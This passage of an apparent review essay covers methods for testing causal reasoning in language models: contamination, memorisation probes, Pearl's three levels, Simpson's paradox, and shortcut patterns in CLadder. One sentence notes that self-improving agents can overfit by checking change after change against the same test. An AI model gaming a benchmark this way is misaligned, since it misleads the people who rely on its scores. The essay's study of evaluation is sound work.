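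Training on these copies can also raise scores on questions that weren't copied. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of MuSR, a test based on short stories such as murder mysteries, accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to about 86%. Accuracy on a separate set of detective stories stayed at about 28%, but this is weak evidence that the gain was limited to questions like MuSR's, because the model was close to guessing on those stories. In a more realistic experiment, each copied question had four rewritten versions among 10,000 training examples, and accuracy on the other half of MuSR was still 10 to 11 points higher than without the copies. The questions in that half were held out, but the model had been trained on others of the same kind. Gains can also extend to other tests. Training on rewritten MBPP problems raised scores on a different programming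 test from 55% to 67%.

Writing scenarios after a model's training data ends ensures that the data contains no copies of them, as long as the developer has given the right end date. But a recent event can have a familiar explanation, as when campers die of fumes in a tent. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined in the last three months of 2025. They asked six models to write fact-checks from memory and compared the models' evidence with the professionals'. Between 17% and 29% of the claims were potentially answerable from older knowledge, which raised scores by as much as 11 points.

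He et al. count a claim as contaminated if the model already has enough evidence to check it. A test of causal relations can't be that strict, because a model must have learned that charcoal gives off carbon monoxide to answer the question about the tent. The tester only needs to make sure the complete case wasn't in the model's training data.

Another defence is to keep the questions private. ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, has 120 private tasks and 120 semi-private ones. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) warns that the semi-private tasks may have leaked because testers have sent them to commercial AI services. It is hard to test a model that runs only on its owner's computers without sending the tasks there. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that even tests with restricted access can enter training data indirectly,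 for instance when one model is trained on another's outputs.

Even if a test stays secret, its scores become inflated when developers keep using it to choose training methods. Suppose a developer compares 100 methods, all with a true accuracy of 80%, on the same 400 secret questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 85%. The winning method will score only about 80% on new questions. The developer has picked the method that was luckiest on these 400 questions, so they are no longer held out.

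Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, worked out how many questions a test needs if developers submit k models, adapting each one to earlier results. If only the best overall score has to stay accurate, the number grows like log k. If users can weight many separate criteria as they like, it can grow like √k, and about log k criteria are enough for this to happen. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000, though the number of questions also depends on constants.

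Allouah and Duchi then attacked four collections of language-model tests with an automated program that submitted thousands of random combinations of two models. In some trials, the program saw a submission's result on each task if no earlier submission had done at least as well on every task. With this information, it succeeded 95% of the time in building a combination that came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. It succeeded 49% of the time when it saw only new records in the overall score. A test that publishes separate scores for causal questions, normative questions, sensitivity and invariance would be open to the same attack.

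Ordinary use of a test seems to do less damage. Allouah and Duchi cite a review of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little severe overfitting. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points to new versions of two famous image tests, on which accuracy fell by 3% to 15%, largely because the new pictures differed from the old ones. The risk of overfitting grows as AI agents start to improve themselves, since they can check one change after another against the same test. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling the agent only whether each change has passed, and limiting the chance of error over the whole run.

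Testers can also use a program to generate questions when the test begins, filling a template with a different device, shelter and group of people each time, so that no model can have read the stories before. But the MuSR results show that a model can improve on a whole family of stories by training on some of them, so the template must be new as well. Generated questions can also contain patterns that give the answers away.

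The most thorough control is to know all the training data and search it for stories about grills in tents. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end processors just to prepare the text for such a search, and their judge model still missed 30% of one type of duplicate among the competition problems. They also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data that Olmo's developers had tried to clean, a problem the developers have since fixed. Most leading models have secret training data, so results from an open model, or from a small model trained on material the testers chose, may not apply to them.

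### Asking a model to complete a graph

When the training data is secret, testers can look for signs of memory in the model's answers. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* does this with six causal graphs from BNLearn, a widely used collection, and four more recent graphs that came from scientific studies. The model always received the name of the dataset, and the researchers set it three tasks:

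- name the remaining variables, given 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of them;
- name the remaining arrows, given all the variables and the same percentages of the arrows;
- complete the whole graph, given some of the variables and the arrows between them.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answers that were correct with the share of the correct answers it found. A perfect score is 1. The table shows the first two tasks at 0%.

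| Graph | Variables, from the name alone | Arrows, from the name and all variables |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Cancer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Child | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Insurance | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Alarm | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Alzheimer's (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| COVID-19, respiratory (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| COVID-19, complications (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Swedish bus delays (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

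On the third task, with a quarter of the variables shown, the model scored 1.00 for the missing arrows of the Asia and Earthquake graphs and 0.86 for those of the Cancer graph. It scored at most 0.10 on the three larger BNLearn graphs. Its best result on a new graph was 0.34, on the Alzheimer's graph.

A model that can list all the variables in Alarm from the name alone has very likely memorised them. The scores for arrows are weaker evidence of memorisation, because a model given "smoker" and "cancer" in a list of variables can draw the arrow between them from general knowledge. The scores are also erratic. For Child, the score for naming variables fell from 1.00 with none shown to 0.11 with a quarter shown.

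The zeros on the memory test don't prove that the model had learned nothing about the new graphs. In a separate experiment, a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in 2021 built graphs step by step and scored 0.56 on the Alzheimer's graph and 0.60 on the respiratory graph. If a model can find about half of the arrows this way, the zeros may partly reflect the form of the request.

The same step-by-step method scored 0.93 on Asia. Memory may explain some of that difference, but the Alzheimer's graph is also harder. Five experts disagreed considerably about it, and the final version contains the arrows that at least two of them accepted. GPT-4 Turbo came out after the new graphs and could have trained on them, but it did about as well as the earlier model. The researchers think the graphs would have been too rare in its training data to memorise.

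### Equal scores on seen and unseen sentences

A model that succeeds by memory should do better on text from its training data than on similar new text. Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, tested this with sentences from medical abstracts. Some sentences came from a dataset whose source abstracts are in The Pile, an open collection of training text, and others came from abstracts published after 2024. Seven models, six of them trained on The Pile, had to classify each sentence as stating a direct causal relation, a conditional one, a correlation or no relation.

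Those six models' accuracy on the two sets differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. But their overall accuracy ranged from 17.5% to 25.1%, and random guessing among four options would give about 25%. Four of them spread their probability almost evenly over the options, with an average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 1.32 to 1.35, close to the maximum of ln 4, or about 1.39. The seventh model, Qwen-7B, scored 32.8%. "No relation" was the right label for 598 of the 1,434 sentences in the older set, so a program that always gave this answer would have scored about 42%, higher than any of the seven models.

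A simple formula shows why equal scores aren't informative here. Suppose a model can work out the answers to a fraction u of the questions, remembers a further fraction m of those it has seen, and guesses the rest. Its expected scores are:

- unseen questions: u + (1 − u)/4
- seen questions: u + m + (1 − u − m)/4

The difference between the scores on seen and unseen questions is ¾m, so equal scores suggest that m is close to zero, but u could still have any value. If both scores are 85%, u is 0.8 and the model is answering most questions without having memorised them. If both are 25%, u is zero and the model does no better than random guessing.

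Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues conclude that the models fail because they lack a structured representation of causes, not because they have seen too few examples. The scores are not enough to establish this. The models may have struggled with the multiple-choice format, especially the four that were not trained to follow instructions. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have learned causal patterns without being able to use them in this test. They add that reliable recall can take more than a hundred repetitions, so the models may not have memorised the older sentences. A more informative comparison would need a task on which the models do clearly better than guessing.

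### Checking the facts first

Making a scenario more unusual helps rule out memory, but it also gives the model more facts to get wrong and more chances to misread the story. In the fan scenario, for instance, the model may take "intake" to mean the side where air comes out.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measures how often a model answers both halves of a question correctly but gets the full question wrong. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Composition Collapse* that one correct answer may be luck, so before asking whether the telephone or flight came first, they ask for each date in several wordings. They count a wrong answer to the full question as a failure to combine the facts only if the model answered consistently across the wordings and got each part right on its own.

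The six models tested had 7 to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Three of them knew the individual facts almost equally well, giving stable and correct answers 88% to 90% of the time. On questions that combined two facts, counting only cases that passed the check that the model knew both, one of the three never failed, another failed 12% of the time and the third failed 47% of the time. Each model had only 17 to 25 such cases, but the gap between the first and the third is large. Models that had only been through pre-training reliably knew so few of the facts that almost none of their cases passed the check, so their wrong answers couldn't count as failures of reasoning. Letting the later models write out their reasoning fixed 70% to 75% of the failures that remained after the check.

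Inventing people and places doesn't solve the problem, because a model can't know anything about them beforehand and the tester has to put the facts in the prompt. When Yu and colleagues did this, one model answered all the separate parts correctly in only 36 of 165 cases, and got the full question wrong in 32 of those 36.

In the fan scenario, a tester could ask whether charcoal gives off carbon monoxide while it glows, which way air moves through an intake, and whether breathing the gas causes headaches. Each question needs several wordings and a separate conversation, so that it doesn't give the model a hint. If the model gets one of these facts wrong, its answer about the fan isn't evidence of whether it has learned the relation. If it answers them all correctly and still answers that the campers are safe, it has either failed to combine the facts or misunderstood the story. The tester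 shouldn't ask in advance whether a grill beside an intake would fill a tent with gas, because that is the question under test. Ana's case needs a similar check for the norm, such as asking whether one should warn friends of a danger they haven't noticed.

Trying questions on people first can help find unclear ones. At least two people without special training solved each task in ARC-AGI-2 before it went into the test. If well-informed readers disagree about how a story turns out, it probably needs rewriting.

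The fact check also leaves fewer usable cases, and it is likely to remove the unfamiliar ones first. It left only 11 to 37 cases per model on the longest chains in Yu and colleagues' test.

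## Questions about why one event followed another

"Why?" can mean different things, even when a scenario is new and the model knows the facts it needs. Someone who asks why a machine failed may want to know what usually accompanies failure, what to change so that fewer machines fail, or what caused this one to fail. These questions match the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy, and a model can answer one kind well and another poorly.

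### Seeing, doing and imagining

Suppose a workshop owner puts an additive in the oil of some machines. Let X stand for whether a machine gets the additive and Y for whether it fails within a year. In the notation of *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), the three kinds of question look like this:

- Seeing, written P(y | x). How often do machines with the additive fail?
- Doing, written P(y | do(x)). How often would machines fail if the owner put the additive in all of them?
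- Imagining, written P(yₓ | x′, y′). One machine got the additive (x′) and failed (y′). Would it have failed without it (x)?

The "do" marks an intervention. *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) defines an intervention as setting a variable to a value and deleting every arrow that leads into that variable in the causal graph. If the owner usually chooses which machines get the additive by their age, the graph has an arrow from age to additive. Putting the additive in every machine removes that arrow, because age no longer affects which machines get it.

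*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) places "why?" at the level of imagining. Counting failures is enough to answer the seeing question, but answering the doing question requires an experiment or knowledge of how the owner chose the machines.

### An additive that seems to do harm

The owner has 200 machines, half of them old, and keeps these records:

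| | With the additive | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Old machines | 40 of 80 failed (50%) | 12 of 20 failed (60%) |
| New machines | 2 of 20 failed (10%) | 16 of 80 failed (20%) |
| All machines | 42 of 100 failed (42%) | 28 of 100 failed (28%) |

Machines with the additive fail more often overall, but less often among both old machines and new ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because age is a confounder, something that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. The owner puts the additive mostly in old machines, which fail more often anyway.

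To remove the effect of age, one takes the failure rate in each age group and weights it by that group's share of all the machines:

P(fail | do(additive)) = Σₐ P(fail | additive, a) × P(a)

Here a stands for age, and each of the two ages has a share of 0.5. The failure rate would be 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.30 if every machine had the additive, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40 if none did. The additive therefore helps, provided that treated and untreated machines of the same age are alike in other ways that affect failure.

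Two questions separate a model that adjusts for age from one that reads off the totals:

- Why do machines with the additive fail more often than the others?
- Should the owner stop using it?

A good answer to the first question is that the owner gives the additive mainly to old machines. The answer to the second is that the owner should not stop using it, as long as the goal is fewer failures and the additive has no other drawbacks. Stopping would raise the number of failures from 70 a year to about 80, while treating every machine would lower it to about 60. A model that relies on the totals will answer that the additive damages machines and that the owner should stop.

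Simpson's paradox appears in many textbooks, so a model may have learned to split the data into groups whenever it sees a table like this. The tester can check by keeping all the numbers and changing the story. Suppose the owner tossed a coin to decide which machines would get the additive, and the table groups machines by whether they ran hot afterwards or stayed cool. Most machines with the additive ran hot, and hot machines failed more often. In this story, the additive does some of its damage by making machines run hot, so adjusting for heat would hide that damage. The coin toss makes the totals a fair comparison, so the correct figures are 42% and 28%, and the owner should stop using the additive.

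Questions about a single machine are harder still. Of the 80 old machines with the additive, 40 failed. Judging by the other old machines, 48 of the 80 would have failed without it. Only 40 of the 80 survived, so between 8 and 40 of those 48 would have failed with or without the additive. The additive therefore made the difference in 0 to 32 of the 40 failures. The records can't show whether one particular old machine would have kept running without the additive, and the answer key should give a model credit for saying so.

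Kasetty and colleagues tested the step from seeing to doing without a story. They told models which variables cause which, named the variables with random letters so that recall couldn't help, described an intervention on one of them, and asked whether one variable still caused a change in another. A model got credit only if it also answered correctly about the system before the intervention. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy was between 93% and 100% in all eight setups, and LLaMA-2's was between 16% and 69%. The GPT models did about as well when real causes and effects from a well-known dataset replaced the letters, so memorised facts didn't seem to hold them back. These models are old now, and the task was easy in one respect, because the prompt stated every arrow, while in the additive example a model has to find the arrow from age in the story.

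*METER* has questions at three levels about the same passage. Without worked examples, Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.5% on finding causes in the passage, 81.9% on predicting what an intervention would do, and 73.1% on judging what would have happened if something had been different. GPT-5 showed almost the same decline. The lowest level differs slightly from Pearl's, because the model looks for causes that the passage states or implies instead of judging which things occur together. The answer key for that level came from existing annotations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers for the other two and people checked them. Part of the decline may therefore come from less certain answer keys.

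### When two causes are each enough

In *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) distinguish general causal questions, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, from questions about single events, such as whether Fred's smoking was responsible for his lung cancer. The usual starting point for single events is the but-for test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first.

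The but-for test works for the campers and their one grill, but it fails when there is a backup. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, in which one person poisons a victim's coffee while another stands ready to do it if the first doesn't. The victim would have died either way, so by the but-for test the poisoner didn't cause the death. Given this case, ChatGPT correctly identified the poisoner's act as the cause. It then wrongly called that act the "but-for" cause, a mistake a tester would miss by checking only which cause it chose.

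The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by letting some facts stay as they were. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, an event X is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other facts such that, if one holds them at their actual values and changes X, the outcome doesn't happen.
3. X contains no unnecessary parts.

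In the coffee case, the second person added no poison. If we hold that fixed and remove the first person's poison, the victim lives, so the first person's act was a cause.

The definition gives a stranger result when both causes operate at once. Suppose Ben and Cara each carry a glowing grill into the tent, and either grill alone would have made everyone ill. Without Ben's grill, everyone would still have become ill, because Cara's was actually there. Only the two grills together meet the conditions, so each is part of a cause but not a cause by itself, though most people would say that both grills caused the illness.

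An answer key for such a story has to allow for this. If the question is "Did Ben's grill make the campers ill?", both yes and no are defensible, depending on what "make" means. Two safer questions are whether the campers would have been ill if only Ben had left his grill outside (yes) and whether they would have been ill if Ben and Cara both had (no). These answers don't depend on a theory of causation. If the tester wants to ask a plain "why" question, the key should accept "both grills" and reject any answer that names only one or says that neither mattered.

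Zhang and colleagues chose a fixed rule instead. When several events were each enough to cause the outcome, the earliest counts as the cause. If they happened together, the one that carries the most responsibility counts. This rule gives the right answer in the coffee example. It would give the wrong answer if someone shot and killed a victim who had already drunk a slow poison, because it would pick the poison as the cause of death.

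An answer key can also require more certainty than the story supports. In one item from *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), Bob presses a red button and a machine beeps. The model must judge the claim that the machine would not have beeped if Bob hadn't pressed the button. GPT-5.2 answered that it depends on whether anything else, such as a timer, could set off the beep. The key counts the claim as valid because a reader would normally assume the button caused the beep, so the older GPT-4-Turbo was marked correct and GPT-5.2 was not. GPT-5.2's answer seems at least as good. Adding a sentence to the story saying that nothing else can make the machine beep would remove the problem.

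### The professor and the pens

People usually pick one of the events an outcome depended on as "the" cause, and their choice depends partly on who did something wrong.

The best-known demonstration is in *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008). A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but in practice both groups take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had, even though both had taken a pen. Knobe and Fraser concluded that moral judgments help produce causal ones.

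If they are right, the two kinds of question depend on each other. What Ana should do depends on what the grill will cause, and what people call the cause of the headaches may depend on who should have known better.

Schwenkler and Sievers, in *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm*, suspect that the effect has more to do with the word "cause" than with how people think about causes. They wrote two versions of the story, one in which the professor was allowed to take pens and one in which he wasn't, and had about 70 people rate their agreement with two statements from 1 to 7. Agreement that Professor Smith "caused the problem" averaged 3.70 when he was allowed to take pens and 5.32 when he wasn't. Agreement that he "took a pen" barely changed, from 5.97 to 5.82, although taking something is also a way of making something happen. They argue that people often use "caused" to assign responsibility. They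 acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because taking a pen is one person's act and the shortage resulted from two people's acts.

Testers should separate questions about dependence from questions about who caused a problem. "Would there have been a pen left if the professor hadn't taken one?" asks only about dependence. If the story says that two pens were on the desk and each person took one, the answer is yes, and it is also yes when the same question is asked about the assistant. The answer to "Who caused the problem?" also depends on the rule about pens. A model that names both people in reply to this second question may understand the causes but use the word "caused" differently from most people.

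### Models and people on the same stories

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people on 144 causal stories taken from 20 cognitive science papers. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is on it, Billy climbs on although he isn't allowed to, and the horse breaks. When asked whether Billy caused it to break, people tend to say yes.

The researchers collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story. They labelled a story "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" in between. GPT-4's answers matched these labels on 43.1% of the stories, the best result of the twelve models. Always answering "no" would have matched about 35%, since 50 of the 144 stories had that label.

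They also measured how much each feature of a story mattered by subtracting the average rate of "yes" answers in stories without the feature from the rate in stories with it. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal. Small models showed no such tendency, while one version of GPT-3.5 showed it more strongly than people did. People also gave more weight to broken rules, like the one about the horse, than to departures from what usually happens. GPT-4 did too, but ChatGPT and that version of GPT-3.5 gave more weight to departures from what usually happens.

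Some of the disagreement could have come from the models misreading the stories, so for each of four models, Nie and colleagues took ten causal stories it had got wrong and asked it to explain its answers. The smallest model misstated the facts in eight of its ten stories. GPT-4 misstated none, so it had understood its stories but weighed the facts differently.

These results are from 2023 and are weak evidence about current models. The 46 ambiguous stories are still instructive because people were almost evenly divided on them, and they make up nearly a third of the set. A yes-or-no answer key would have marked the slight majority's answer as correct.

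Zhang and colleagues' successor, HCR-Bench, has that weakness. It expands 133 stories about causes, which came with majority answers from earlier experiments on people, to 1,093, mostly by having GPT-4o move the same reasoning to a new setting. In one story, Janet's job is to oil a machine, and she forgets. Kate, who works in human resources, notices but also does nothing, and the machine breaks. The question is whether Kate's not oiling the machine caused the breakdown, and the answer in the key is yes.

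Seven models without special help scored between 58.7% and 64.9%, and two reasoning models did worse, at 55.0% and 57.1%. Always saying "yes" would have scored 53.8%. But four people who answered 100 of the questions averaged only 65.8%, not far above the models. Such a low human score suggests that many of the questions have no clear right answer.

Scores rose when the researchers had models list the events in a story and judge whether each was necessary, sufficient, intended or against a norm. A fixed set of rules then turned those judgments into a yes or no. GPT-4 went from 63.8% to 71.8%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from 57.1% to 69.7%. Part of the gain comes from the test's design, because the researchers had used the same rules to check that each rewritten story matched its answer. On the original set of stories, which also included some about intentions, GPT-4 still gained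 almost 9 points.

### Running the model's mechanism

Another way to avoid disputed answers is to have the model write down how the whole system works, and then run what it wrote. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) does this with small artificial systems in which every variable is either on or off. The model is given tables of results from various interventions and must write a formula for each variable that depends on others. A program then uses the formulas to predict the results of interventions that the model wasn't given. Any set of formulas that predicts correctly gets full credit, however it is written.

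Unseen interventions matter because they can distinguish between formulas that fit the same observations. Suppose a switch turns on a lamp, and an alarm sounds whenever the lamp is on. If nobody interferes, the formulas "alarm = lamp" and "alarm = switch" both fit. If someone holds the lamp off while the switch is on, the alarm should stay silent under the first formula but sound under the second.

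Batzoglou also varied how much information the model received. In the easiest version, it was given the full order in which variables can influence one another. In a harder version, it was given only which variables had no causes within the system, and in the hardest it had to infer that too. The results table gives the share of problems in which the formulas reproduced every table, including those the model had not seen.

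| What the model is told | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Search program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full causal order | 34.4% | 29.2% | 26.0% | 59.6% |
| Only which variables have no causes | 29.2% | 16.4% | 12.0% | 53.6% |
| Neither | 2% | 0% | 3% | 56% |

The search program tries formulas within a fixed budget until it finds ones that fit the tables. It succeeded in 98% of the problems with a known order, but its formulas correctly predicted the results of every unseen intervention in only about 60%. The tables therefore often allowed more than one mechanism, and some of the models' failures must also be due to bad luck in choosing among mechanisms that fit.

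Batzoglou added more interventions to 100 of the problems until no known alternative formulas still fit the tables. After that, every language-model answer that reproduced the tables also passed the tests on all the unseen interventions. The remaining difficulty was finding any formulas that fit, which was still harder when the order was hidden.

Models were often partly right. When the order was hidden, GPT-5.4 scored 0.89 out of 1 for identifying which variables influence which, but it got the complete set of influences right in only 28% of problems. Marking each influence separately would have made it look much more capable. Models did far better when Batzoglou gave them a working mechanism and asked for a different one that fitted the same tables, plus an experiment to tell the two apart. GPT-5.4 succeeded at this in 84% of cases when the order was hidden and 96% when it was known.

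The models had to answer directly, without running code. A model that could write and run its own search program might do much better, but that would test a different skill. The systems also contain no noise, hidden variables or ordinary language. This makes exact marking possible, but it also makes the systems unlike the campers' tent.

### The same model with different evidence

*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) also uses Simpson's paradox, and shows that a model can have an ability and not use it. Xun trained small models from scratch on invented systems of numbers. In every test system, a hidden confounder made Y tend to fall as X rose, although raising X by intervention would make Y rise. The prompt contained some records from the system, and the model had to predict Y for several values of X set by intervention. The model had the direction right if its predictions rose with X.

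One trained model answered with four intervention records in the prompt and a varying number of observational records, which show the system when nobody interferes. The question stayed the same throughout. Results for the 37 systems that Xun could compare were:

| Observational records added | Right direction | Nearly flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 22 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 17 | 9 | 11 |

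Every prompt included the interventions, which held the information the model needed. Adding observations made the model's answer less clear and then, in many systems, reversed it. In a separate comparison on 33 systems, Xun replaced the numbers in four observational records with zeros without changing the prompt's layout. Correct directions rose from 16 to 25, and reversals fell from 9 to 1. The content of the records therefore caused errors, not just the length of the prompt.

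Xun averaged predictions over eight fresh sets of records to reduce errors due to chance. Each record is a single noisy reading, so even perfect inference from four records would get the direction wrong 26% of the time. Averaging lowered that to 9%, and the reversal rate with four observational records was well above 9%.

The high scores are less reliable evidence than the reversals because X had a positive effect in every system the models trained on, so a model could do well by always predicting a rise. Xun found this habit when testing the models on systems from CLadder, a benchmark of formal causal questions. A model trained only with intervention records in its prompts got 41 of 50 directions right on Xun's own systems, but it predicted the wrong direction in 24 of 27 CLadder systems where the effect was negative. But this habit can't explain why extra observations made predictions fall,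 so the main result still holds.

More experimental data in training didn't fix the problem. When prompts contained only observations, Xun raised the share of interventional questions in training from none to all, and the models got no better at identifying the causal direction. With the confounder hidden, those prompts didn't contain enough information to determine it. When prompts mixed observations and interventions, a model with 0.93 billion parameters still reversed the direction in 14 of 44 systems, compared with 3 of 50 for a model trained and tested on interventions alone.

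Xun's models are tiny by current standards and take only numbers as input, so a large chatbot may handle mixed evidence better. A tester can check this with two prompts about the workshop. The first describes a trial in which the owner assigned the additive by coin toss and machines with it failed less often. The second describes the same trial and adds the misleading totals from the owner's old records. If the model recommends the additive after the first prompt but advises against it after the second, it can interpret an experiment but gives more weight to a weaker kind of evidence.

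## Surface patterns that yield right answers

Xun found that small models take a shortcut by always predicting a rise. A shortcut still works on new questions if the process used to write them gives them all the same surface feature.

Suppose a program generates stories about campers, each ending with the question "Will they wake up ill?" Every dangerous story mentions that the campers zip the door shut, and no safe story does. A model trained on a few hundred of these stories can learn that "zip" goes with "yes", and it will then do well on thousands more that it has never read.

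Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how much surface patterns can raise scores on VSI-Bench, a test with questions about videos. They trained a model on 10,000 questions made from the same templates but about other scenes, then tested it without the videos. Its score rose from 25.9 to 44.7. With the videos, the same training raised its score from 36.7 to 57.1, only a slightly larger gain. The model had probably learned patterns in the answers, such as 2 being the answer to over half of the counting questions.

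### How CLadder builds a question

CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is a program that generates causal questions. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each item has a causal graph, a query about it, an engine that computes the yes-or-no answer, and a template that turns the graph and query into English. The queries cover all three levels of Pearl's hierarchy. A tester can produce thousands of new questions this way.

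*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) quotes a typical item in which an alarm rings for 42% of people who don't drink coffee and 66% of people who do. The question is whether drinking coffee will increase the chance that the alarm rings, and the answer is yes.

If nothing influences both coffee drinking and the alarm, comparing the two figures is the correct method. A confounder can make the comparison misleading, as happened with the totals in the workshop with the additive. A test needs many questions where the comparison gives the wrong answer to distinguish a model that uses the graph from one that only compares numbers.

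### The patterns in CLadder

CLadder has few such questions. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, reran the 2023 program to generate 9,866 new questions. For those about the average effect of an intervention, nearly every answer can be determined from the first two probabilities in the text and whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". Some of these questions list seven probabilities, but the other five make almost no difference to the answer.

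The order of the numbers may explain why surface patterns can yield right answers even to confounded questions. Suppose a question about the workshop began with the old machines, and 60% of them failed without the additive and 50% with it. A model could answer correctly by comparing those two figures, without adjusting for age.

Questions about collider bias are even easier. This bias arises when someone selects cases by an effect that two causes share. If a hospital admits only people with one of two unrelated diseases, every patient without the first disease must have the second, so the diseases look related. CLadder reports a correlation of this kind and asks whether it means that one thing affects the other. The program computes the correlation, but the answer depends only on whether the question contains "affects" or "does not affect".

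Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, a simple method that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs were features such as the length of the question, the presence of certain words, and which of the first two probabilities was larger. Without seeing the graph, it correctly answered 87% of the questions it hadn't trained on. The table compares it with language models on some of the ten question types.

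| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Overall probability of an outcome | 93.8% | 82.8% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| What would have happened, by fixed rules | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

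An earlier check had missed these patterns. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the words and word pairs in 19 tests. The classifiers could predict answers to some extent in nine of them, but CLadder ranked among the tests least open to shortcuts. Their method couldn't have found CLadder's main pattern, in which a larger second number means "yes" if the question says "increase" and "no" if it says "decrease". Counting words doesn't show that 66 is more than 42, and the classifiers added up the evidence from each feature separately, although neither feature here is any use without the other.

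Language models can learn these patterns too. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on published CLadder questions. All four scored between 52% and 64% on the new questions before training, above 80% after training on 2,000 published questions, and above 94% after 16,000. The small models improved about as fast as the large one, which would be surprising if they were learning to reason about causes.

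### Taking away what the answer depends on

Clarke and colleagues also tested whether five leading models needed the information in the questions. They removed the background, then the description of the causal graph, then both. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Next they removed the first probability, or the second, or all of them. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

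They concluded that the models most likely do well on CLadder by using superficial patterns learned from its published data. But the deletions are weaker evidence for this than they seem.

A model could often fill in the missing graph. The new questions were about everyday things, whose causes a reader can guess, and the remaining numbers also give hints. For example, if a question lists how patients fared with and without an assigned treatment, and then how many in each group took the drug, a statistician can tell which calculation to use. Where there are no hints, a sensible reader might assume that there is no confounding and compare the two figures. The small drop therefore shows that ignoring the graph rarely leads to a wrong answer on CLadder, but it doesn't show that the models ignored the graph when they had it.

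Nor is 50% the right expectation when only one number is missing. Suppose two probabilities are independent and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and a reader sees only the first, p. The best guess is that the hidden one is lower if p is above ½ and higher otherwise. This guess is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), and averaged over all values of p that comes to

∫₀¹ max(p, 1 − p) dp = ¾.

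Under the simple distribution assumed here, a reader with no knowledge of CLadder could score 75% on such comparisons. CLadder's probabilities don't follow that distribution, so the exact figure will differ. Scores above chance with every number removed are harder to explain without prior exposure to the data. In CLadder's easier set, for instance, the story usually fixes the direction of each effect, so a model that had seen the published data could answer from the story alone.

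Two results in the table also fit the conclusion poorly. The collider questions have the simplest pattern, so a model that had learned CLadder's patterns should do best on them. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 70% of them correctly with reasoning, and several other models scored close to 50%. On questions about what would have happened under fixed rules, the two reasoning models scored above 93%, while the random forest did no better than chance. The patterns Clarke and colleagues identified don't explain those high scores, though a subtler pattern might.

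Newer models do better on CLadder. Clarke and colleagues attribute this to exposure to its data, copies of which have spread widely, but newer models are also better at most things. GPT-5.5 gained 13 points when it was allowed to reason before answering, with no change in its training data. Recognising a familiar pattern shouldn't need so much reasoning, although applying a learned rule to several numbers might.

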